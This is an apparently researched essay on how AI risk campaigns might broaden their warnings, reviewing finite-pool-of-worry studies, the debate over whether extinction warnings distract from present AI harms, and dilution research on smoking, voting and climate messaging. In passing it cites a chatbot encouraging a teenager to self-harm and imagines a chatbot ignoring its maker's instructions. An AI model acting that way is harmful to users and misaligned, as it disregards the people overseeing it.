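Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. Weber, who had proposed the hypothesis, was a co-author. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

An earlier poster on the project, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, describes a dataset of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change, which the poster summarizes as "worry begets worry". People saw some similarity between the two threats, but that did not fully explain why the worries rose together.

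Attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to the virus, unlike attention to climate change and terrorism. This looks a lot like the recession in Zhu's data from 30 years earlier. Lockdowns put people out of work, so news about the virus was also news about the economy.

The results in Norway were more mixed. Gregersen and colleagues followed 7,998 people from January 2020, before the virus reached the country, to January 2021. In the full samples for the two years, average worry about climate change fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. But among the 2,065 people who answered questions on both threats, those who feared the virus more did not lose more worry about the climate, though they should have if people had a fixed supply of worry. If anything, people who were more worried about infection were slightly more worried about climate change too.

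The fall was also concentrated among people born before 1980, although younger people were no less worried about the virus than most older people. But Norway had relatively few deaths, and its people were not very afraid of catching the disease, so there may have been little new worry to displace the old. The survey's questions about infection also did not cover worry about money, loneliness or the health service.

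*Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) adds that Germans were more concerned about the climate and the environment during the pandemic, at least for a time. But in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, people surveyed in 2022 saw less danger to health from air pollution than people surveyed in 2018 and 2019, as a finite pool of worry would predict. The researchers interviewed different people in the two surveys and switched from face-to-face to online interviews. They took steps to make the samples comparable, but the comparison is still weaker evidence than following the same people would be.

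### Why the Twitter studies disagree

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, reached the opposite conclusion about worry after analysing nearly 19 million tweets that mentioned climate change. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the yearly number fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though more people were using Twitter. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer climate tweets, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger.

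The yearly totals are weaker evidence than the daily pattern. 2019 was the year of the climate strikes, so some decline afterwards was likely anyway, whereas Smirnov and Hsieh's daily analysis accounted for news coverage, natural disasters and politics. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) found the same daily pattern in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three different word lists to detect emotion. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

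Nobody disputes the drop in tweet volume, which matches what Sisco and Evensen and their colleagues found. The drop was even larger on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined all links shared on Facebook in the United States and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. The dispute is about whether the decline in fear expressed in tweets shows that people were less afraid.

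A fall in the share of climate tweets that are fearful need not mean that people are less worried about the climate, because tweets record what people express and the mix of people tweeting can change. In a hypothetical example, alarmed members of the public post 40 tweets about climate change on an ordinary day, half of them fearful, and journalists and researchers post 60, a tenth of them fearful. That makes 26 fearful tweets out of 100, or 26%. Then the pandemic worsens. Everyone remains as worried about the climate as before, but the alarmed members of the public are busy tweeting about hospitals and post only 10 climate tweets, still half of them fearful. The journalists and researchers post as before, so 11 of the 70 climate tweets are now fearful, or 16%.

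These figures are invented, and no one has shown that this happened. But the controls Smirnov and Hsieh describe deal with events in the world, not with who was posting. To rule out this explanation, they would have to follow the same accounts over time.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, because asking "How worried are you about climate change?" reminds people of climate change. Someone who hasn't thought about it for months can still tick "very worried", so a survey could miss a real decline in everyday worry. Tweets may be the better guide to how much a worry occupies people during the day, while surveys are the better guide to whether people have a settled judgement that something is frightening.

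In the terms used for AI polls, the pandemic cut the salience of climate change but left concern about it mostly intact. *Credible Threat*, an online experiment with Americans, suggests why campaigners should care about both salience and concern. People tended to support policies on whichever threat, the pandemic or climate change, they were focusing on at the time. The researchers took this as evidence that people have a limited supply of worry, but the result fits a limited supply of attention at least as well. People may keep worrying about one threat while supporting policies on another that has their attention.

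### From a pandemic to a campaign

The findings on worry probably apply to broadening the category better than the findings on attention do. COVID-19 closed schools, killed people's relatives and dominated the news for months. If it reduced worry about climate change by a tenth of a point or not at all, a paragraph on climate change in a statement about AI is very unlikely to use up the worry readers would have had about AI, though it might still dilute the statement.

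This reassurance may apply less to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, because attitudes become more stable as people get used to a subject. The older studies, which found falls in climate worry, mostly date from the recession after 2008, when climate change was less familiar to the public. Most people have known about the danger of losing control of AI for only a few years, so their worry about it may be closer to climate worry in 2008 than in 2020, and easier to displace.

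The pandemic almost certainly exaggerates how much attention one threat takes from another, because no coalition of AI and climate groups is going to get its subject into one in every 65 tweets, as the pandemic did. The loss of attention may also be temporary. Sharing of climate content on Facebook recovered briefly during record wildfires in the autumn of 2020, even though the pandemic was far from over, and then fell back.

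On the other hand, a broader campaign has to divide its own time between threats, whereas the pandemic did not require climate groups to talk about viruses. A spokesperson who gets three minutes on the radio and spends two of them on nuclear weapons and the climate has one left for AI. This is true whether or not worry about one threat reduces worry about another. Broadening makes up for the lost time only if the wider subject brings in enough extra airtime, or enough listeners who would have switched off a warning about AI alone. With the same split, the spokesperson would need three times as much airtime to spend three minutes on AI.

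A pandemic also doesn't come with an explanation of how it relates to other threats, but people who broaden a warning can supply one. In *The politics of intersecting crises*, Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of such an explanation in four surveys in the United States and Canada. They randomly assigned people to read either about COVID-19 alone or a text that likened climate change to it, as another problem that grows exponentially and is best tackled early. The individual surveys gave inconsistent results, but in the combined data the comparison raised worry about climate change by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). This increase is small, about the size of the changes that Evensen and colleagues dismissed as minor.

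The same researchers compared Canadians' answers from December 2019 and May 2020, and found that people in places with more COVID-19 did not come to see climate change as less important. Their sample was too small to detect an effect below about 0.2 standard deviations, so concern could still have declined slightly. When they asked people to choose between pandemic relief packages, adding the most popular climate measures raised support by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada. Combining the two problems in one policy did not reduce support, at least when the additions were measures like clean energy that many people already wanted.

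Of these studies, the reading experiment comes closest to a deliberate broadening, and it measured the effect on the added threat, climate change. Climate change gained from being linked to a pandemic that people were already thinking about. AI would be in the same position if the Bulletin added it to a statement about nuclear war during a nuclear crisis. But when an AI group adds climate change to its own warning, AI is in the pandemic's position, and the combined result for climate worry doesn't show how the addition affects concern about the original threat. Experiments with headlines about AI's present and future dangers come closer to measuring that.

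## Do warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms, or the reverse?

In June 2023, less than a month after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained of "doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". The complaint rests on what researchers call the distraction hypothesis, the claim that warnings about AI extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms.

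The worry predates the statement and has persisted since. Before ChatGPT came out, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies' alarming announcements were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

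If warnings about extinction can draw attention away from present harms, then adding deepfakes or children's safety to a warning about loss of control might draw attention away from loss of control. This second effect would be the bigger problem for a campaign that puts extinction first, but researchers have studied it much less than the first.

### Four claims in one

Nature's editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages governments to race to build one, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They said this fear also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities go unheard.

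Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender made a blunter case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accused company laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports that misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They wrote that AI was already contributing to wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography. They thought the result of this misdirection was visible in the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises that the pair called "toothless".

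Other critics, the ethicists quoted in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, put some of the blame on reporters who invite predictions of disaster. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested that the distraction might work through imitation. People and institutions have finite attention, and people copy one another's choice of what to attend to, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. They expected climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to lose attention too, although the Center for AI Safety had named nuclear war and pandemics in its own statement.

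The hypothesis therefore contains at least four claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| What warnings of extinction supposedly take away | How | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Randomised experiments |
| News space | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms | Counts of stories by type of harm |
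| Money | Funders neglect work on present harms | Grants to a few organisations |
| Regulation | Officials plan for future systems and leave today's alone | Examples of laws, bills and summits |

Only the claim about individual concern has been tested directly, and the others could be true even if it is false. For example, a newspaper could drop a story about a biased hiring tool to make room for one about extinction without making any reader less worried about bias. Similarly, during the pandemic, people tweeted less about climate change but mostly stayed as worried about it.

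### Walking and chewing gum

Within weeks of Nature's editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*, calling it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also thought the dangers were connected, because a society will find it harder to deal with every other threat if, for example, addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health.

This answers the claim about individual concern well, but the other three less well. A front page has limited room, and a foundation can spend a dollar only once. Price (2023) later accepted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that time and money are finite, but took this as a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation.

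Price and Connelly complained mainly about the burden of proof. They argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price and Connelly suggested this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. By that standard, anyone who dismisses extinction as fearmongering would need to be almost certain of being right.

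The comparison with aviation is loose, since airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and learn from each crash. But even if the principle is sound, it shows only that extinction deserves attention. Giving it that attention could still take some away from other problems.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalised the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether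 talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract people from present harms.

They found most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained both the money and the fear more simply. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. AI companies also sometimes address present problems. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from its Gemini system "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

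Swoboda and colleagues conceded that there may be trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent it. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, which is fair given the evidence its proponents had offered, though the argument could still be true. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

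### The headline experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individual concern by showing people different news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, all recruited through the survey platform Prolific and barred from taking part twice. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

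Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

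Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The researchers used three measures:

- Capability was how likely people thought it that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome.
- Likelihood was how likely they thought the outcome was within the next ten years.
- Impact was how significant they thought the outcome would be if it happened.

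Study 1 measured only capability, on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked about each separately, on ten-point scales. Study 3 used all three measures, with capability rated on both a five-point and a ten-point scale.

The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential threats, in points on the scale. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

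| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
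| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe without making them think it less capable of causing present harms. If anything, the rating for present harms rose too, by about two thirds as much as the rating for existential risks in Study 1, though the evidence for this was weaker in Study 3.

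Only the result in the bottom row of the table favours the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that threshold is too arbitrary to justify ignoring a result so close to it. However, Study 2 tested 27 hypotheses, so one or two unadjusted p-values below 0.05 would be expected by chance alone.

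Study 3 is more helpful because it asked about impact again. This time the rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect in Study 3 was probably no worse than a fall of 0.2 points. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero. On this evidence, a large distraction effect seems unlikely, but a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

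Even a real fall on this scale might not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate job losses a 7 instead of an 8 because "significant" now seems to mean something bigger. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of benefits. If human extinction and biased software get similar scores, the scale is probably not measuring how bad people think each would be.

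Hoes has described the findings more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong, though he had already changed his mind more than a year earlier.

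### What five headlines can't show

The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Years of coverage could have a different effect, because repetition might strengthen the message or people might get used to it. The participants also couldn't choose what to read. In ordinary life, distraction might happen mainly through choice, as when someone with ten minutes for the news reads a story about AI extinction and skips one about benefit claims.

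Several features of the design make the estimates harder to apply elsewhere. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, but people who take online surveys for money may know more about AI than other people do. ChatGPT's rewriting removed differences in style between the headlines, which may have made the alarming ones less alarming. The control group read nothing, so the measured effects combine the effect of the headlines' specific content with the effect of reading anything about AI.

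The biggest limitation is that ratings like these measure something close to concern but reveal little about salience. Nobody had to name the AI danger that came to mind first, or choose which one the government should deal with. Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes across the studies did include some closer to this, such as rankings of AI's effects, the importance of other societal issues, support for AI policies, and whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. But they test the distraction hypothesis only on capability, likelihood and impact. The rankings and the question about other issues would be a better test of crowding out, because even someone who rates everything highly has to put one thing first in a ranking.

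### Do present harms distract from extinction?

The important question for a campaign deciding whether to add present harms to its warning is whether reading about those harms makes people more or less concerned about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could show this, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks as well. A chart for Study 3 shows that group's ratings next to those of the other groups, but the text of the article reports no estimate of the difference and no test of whether it could be due to chance. Another researcher could calculate both from the data, which are in a public archive.

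The finding that existential warnings do not distract from present harms therefore does not settle whether attention to present harms distracts from existential risk. The two effects may differ because participants rated present harms well above existential risks on both capability and likelihood, and a belief most people already hold firmly may be hard to shift. Existential risk is less familiar, so opinions about it may change more easily in either direction.

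A story about a present harm could plausibly make readers either more or less worried about extinction. A reader who learns that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself might conclude that companies don't control what they sell, which makes a more serious loss of control easier to imagine. Another reader might see a shoddy product with familiar faults and doubt that it could take over the world. Hanna and Bender hold something like this second view. They compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question, and regard talk of such systems going rogue as fantasy.

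Participants gave existential risks low scores for likelihood but not for impact, so the main obstacle for a campaign seems to be that people don't expect such a catastrophe. A longer list of AI harms would not remove that obstacle unless it also made catastrophe more believable. However, the likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so a participant who feared extinction in 2050 could still have given it the lowest score.

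No group read about both kinds of danger together, which is what a broadened campaign would publish. These data could therefore be used to estimate how stories about present harms alone affect views of extinction, but not the effect of a story that links the two.

There is a little evidence of the reverse shift outside experiments. *From Paperclips to Bombs* tracks discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people debated AI extinction long before ChatGPT. The discussion moved strongly towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and moved further in that direction, by a smaller amount, after GPT-4's. Most contributors wrote about the full range of risks, so the forum had not split into rival camps. If present dangers can take a larger share of discussion even there, they could presumably do so among people with no prior interest in extinction. But this shift followed product releases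 rather than a campaign, and because the discussion was growing, the number of posts about extinction could have risen even as their share fell.

### How AI news divides among risks

Little of the news about AI's dangers is about extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

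| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article can mention several risks. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, roughly one for every seven that mentioned a societal risk. Right-leaning outlets gave it slightly more attention (9.1%) than left-leaning ones (6.8%), and it got more attention in Europe and the Middle East than elsewhere. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that coverage varied by country for every category of AI risk except privacy and security.

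These figures are some evidence against the complaint that doomsday talk dominates debates about AI, but they do not refute it. The count gives a front-page interview with a famous scientist the same weight as a line near the end of a business story. GPT-4o also put about 15% of effects in a clearly wrong category when Allaham and colleagues checked it against 1,060 effects that people had classified by hand. And the 7.2% figure leaves out some news about catastrophic misuse, because instructions for making biological weapons came under content safety.

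The study also can't show whether extinction stories replaced others, since it reports one share for nearly three years. A change in shares wouldn't show this either. Suppose a newspaper normally runs 40 stories a week about AI's dangers, four of them about extinction. The week after a famous scientist's warning, it runs 60, of which 24 are about extinction. The share about other dangers drops from 90% to 60%, yet there are 36 such stories in both weeks. Extinction stories crowd out others only if the number of other stories falls below what it would otherwise have been. The spring of 2023 would be a good period to examine, because several prominent warnings came within about ten weeks.

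### Grants, searches and laws

Most of the evidence on money comes from Grunewald, who checked in late 2023 what had happened to people and organisations working on present harms after warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this check when they suggest that attention to extinction may even raise attention to other risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

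So funding for the critics did not collapse. But these are a few grants from large foundations, which can take months to award them. They also don't show what the same organisations would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in AI was growing so fast that almost anyone working on it might have raised more money.

Grunewald modelled weekly Google searches for various names and topics from January 2022, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about AI extinction rose, searches about copyright were somewhat lower, by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender were somewhat higher, by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations respectively. There was no clear relationship for most of the other names and topics. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, called this weak evidence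 because other events could have driven both kinds of search.

Swoboda and colleagues and Grunewald both point to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. The Bletchley summit fits their argument less well, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that warnings of extinction crowd out present harms. The British organisers said they chose this focus because countries could deal with present harms through their own laws and existing international talks. It is impossible to tell from the policies alone which explanation is right, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the warnings.

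Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published more than three years after Nature's editorial. They took Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but thought the question of effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulation was still open.

One example in Swoboda and colleagues' paper may be better evidence for the reverse effect. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He argued partly that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive, so he was using other risks as a reason to reject a law about catastrophe. He also said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation,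 and that concern may well have mattered more.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes governments' move away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit as "all to the good" for the time being, because resources are limited and more urgent AI risks should get most of them. But the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi a year later left out present harms as well as existential risk.

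## Does adding more harms to a warning strengthen it or weaken it?

An AI campaign writing a leaflet has to decide how many dangers to include. A short version would warn only that companies may lose control of the systems they are building and that everyone could die. A longer version would add lost jobs, deepfakes, biased hiring tools and chatbots that hurt children. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't show which version would work better, because each participant read about only one kind of danger. Most of the useful research is about other subjects, including litter, smoking and climate policy.

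### Adding and averaging

Suppose a reader rates the danger of extinction at 9 out of 10 and the danger of biased hiring tools at 3. If she judges a leaflet by adding up its harms, one that lists both scores 12 and is stronger than one that lists only extinction. If she averages them, the leaflet that lists both scores 6 and is weaker. Pairing extinction with another harm she rated at 9 would keep the average at 9, so under averaging, adding a harm weakens the warning only if she rates it lower.

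*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2011) reports that people who write a message tend to treat each extra item as adding to its effect, while readers tend to average the items. Most of its seven studies used attractive things such as music players, but one used a penalty, which makes it a better guide to warnings. The researchers asked 112 students to imagine a road sign giving the penalty for littering. For some students the penalty was a $750 fine, and for others it was the same fine plus two hours of community service. Students rated the second penalty less severe, although it is plainly harsher. It scored 5.22 on a seven-point scale, against 5.83 for the fine alone. When the researchers asked 29 government employees which penalty they would recommend, 25 chose the one with community service.

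A second strong item seems to do no damage. In another of the studies, students offered less for a room when a hotel advertised a five-star pool and a three-star restaurant than when it advertised the pool alone. In a follow-up with only about 19 people, participants offered slightly more when the restaurant had five stars. By this logic, naming pandemics and nuclear war beside AI probably did little to weaken the Center for AI Safety's warning, since most readers think both are grave. Adding a minor concern, such as self-service tills, probably would have weakened it.

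Psychologists had found a similar pattern in how people make predictions. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. An earlier experiment by James Shanteau shows it. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and Box B held the reverse. After two white beads, the chance that the experimenter was using Box A was about 84%, but participants put it at 69.3% on average. The next two beads were white and red. That pair is equally likely from either box (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 both times), so the correct answer was still 84%, but the average estimate fell to 64.0%. After another white and red, it fell to 60.6%.

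Present harms from AI are not irrelevant in the way that a white and a red bead are, so the comparison is limited. Researchers also dispute why dilution happens when people judge other people. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the irrelevant details in the 1981 experiments made a person seem a poorer example of his type, and that details that fit the type could remove or reverse the effect. If warnings work the same way, a story about a chatbot that ignored its maker's instructions might strengthen a warning about loss of control, while a paragraph on data centres' water use might weaken it.

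### Ten reasons to stop smoking

*“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) comes closest to testing the two leaflets. It took lists that organisations had published to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise, and compared each one with a version that kept only the two or three strongest reasons. The smoking list, from the US National Institutes of Health, included heart attacks and lung cancer but also better-smelling clothes.

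| List and readers | What they rated, from 1 to 7 | Two or three reasons | Ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 34 smokers | Severity of the consequences | 6.39 | 4.80 |
| Smoking, 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.36 | 3.90 |
| Voting, 107 students | Importance of voting | 6.20 | 5.48 |
| Voting, 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Exercise, students who like thinking hard | Likelihood of exercising | 4.99 | 3.66 |
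| Exercise, students who don't | Likelihood of exercising | 4.21 | 4.62 |

The short list did better in every comparison except the last, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked another 34 people to imagine designing the anti-smoking campaign, 88% recommended the list of ten.

The smoking result is suspiciously large. When participants rated each reason separately, the two strong ones averaged 6.61 and the other eight averaged 5.79. Averaging all ten gives about 5.95, roughly 0.7 points below the strong two alone, but the smokers' ratings of severity dropped by 1.6. Either something besides averaging lowered the ratings, or the small sample exaggerated the effect. Response rates were also low for the emails about voting and exercise, which only about one student in fifteen or twenty answered. These results are therefore better evidence for the direction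 of the effect than for its size.

Readers who aren't paying much attention may respond differently. Weaver, Hock and Garcia describe an older experiment in which students read arguments for a new university exam. Those who would have to sit it found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine bad ones. Students it would never affect found the nine more persuasive, apparently because they judged by the number of arguments. There are hints of the same split in the exercise study. Most people give AI extinction little thought, so a long list might impress them but put off a journalist or a legislator's adviser who read it closely.

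Across four studies in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found that people average the items in a bundle when they see it alone, but add them up when they compare two bundles side by side. A campaign's staff will usually compare drafts side by side, so the longer draft will look stronger to them than to the public, who will see only the printed version.

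This evidence doesn't show how adding lesser harms affects belief in the gravest one. The smokers rated the consequences of smoking as a group, and nobody asked whether lung cancer seemed less serious to people who had also read about smoking's effects on their clothes. An AI campaign might accept a lower overall rating for its leaflet if readers still remembered the part about losing control of AI.

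### Which harm is the weak one?

Adding other harms to an AI warning about extinction dilutes its severity, but readers also have to believe the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential risks were much less likely than present harms.

Suppose a reader scores harms by how much they worry him, and gives lost jobs 8 and extinction 3 because he doesn't expect extinction to happen. If a leaflet's score is the average of the harms it covers, a leaflet on extinction alone scores 3, and adding jobs raises it to 5.5. A group campaigning about jobs loses by the merger, since its own leaflet would have scored 8. This may be why people worried about extinction can see a broad message as an improvement, while people worried about work can see it as a nuisance.

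But the reader in this example still gives extinction a 3. The leaflet's score went up because he cares about jobs, and a campaign couldn't learn that by testing only the overall impression.

### Joining climate policy to jobs and housing

Climate campaigners have tried adding policies instead of harms. The American proposal for a Green New Deal combined clean energy with jobs and social programmes in the hope that people would support the whole package because they wanted one part of it.

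In 2020 the political scientists Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested the idea in two conjoint experiments with a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. The experiments randomly combined policies from a list of 40 climate, social and economic measures into packages, to estimate how much each policy raised or lowered support. Affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage and a job guarantee all made climate packages more popular, according to Auburn University's notice of a talk by Bergquist. The effect was stronger among people of colour.

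Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs to climate packages raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points compared with packages that had no economic policy, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*. Support rose among Democrats and stayed about the same among Republicans, according to *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024).

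Marshall and colleagues found no such gain in their own experiment. They asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity standard. One group saw the policies alone, and the other four groups each saw them with a particular kind of addition. Answers ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

| Addition to the climate policy | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
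|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

The last row shows that a narrower gap between the two sides doesn't necessarily mean more support. Adding a pause in regulation to climate policies, to appeal to conservatives, halved the gap mainly because liberal support fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Conservative support barely moved, from 0.44 to 0.46. Adding social justice measures lowered conservative support without clearly raising liberal support. In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, attributes this to negativity bias, meaning that people oppose what they dislike more strongly than they support what they like.

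The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found that adding economic policies barely changed support among Republicans or conservatives, and Marshall and colleagues saw a slight rise among the most liberal that was too small to distinguish from chance. The added policies differed too, and a job guarantee may be more popular than a tax rise on households earning over $400,000, one of the four economic policies in the later study. Participants in conjoint experiments also usually compare packages side by side, and Weaver and Garcia found that people add up the parts when they compare this way. The later study's design is closer to the situation of a voter who hears about one bill on the news.

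If AI followed the climate pattern, which harms a warning included would matter more than how many. Few people in either party defend harm to children. Measures against racial bias might lose conservative votes, and liberals might object to a promise to cut other technology rules in exchange for safety tests.

### Changing the reason

Campaigners can also give a different reason for the same policy. In Bernauer and McGrath's *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), 1,664 Americans in two experiments read texts that justified climate policy either by the risks it would reduce or by its benefits for the economy, community life or health. The reason they read made no reliable difference to their support for government policy or their willingness to change their own behaviour or act as environmental citizens. Among people who doubted that climate change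 was serious, the alternative reasons sometimes seemed to lower support for policy, but the effect was not statistically clear.

Bernauer and McGrath copied much of their design from an earlier study that did find effects, so their failure to find any is informative. They think people had already heard so many claims about the climate that one more text could not shift them, except possibly those who knew little about the subject or had weak opinions. Much of the public may be in that position on AI, so an argument that did not shift people on climate change in 2016 might still shift them on loss of control now.

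Their experiments replaced one reason with another, but a broadened AI warning would give several at once. They called for trials of combined reasons. Until those were done, they advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because time, money and public attention are limited and the other reasons had shown no benefit.

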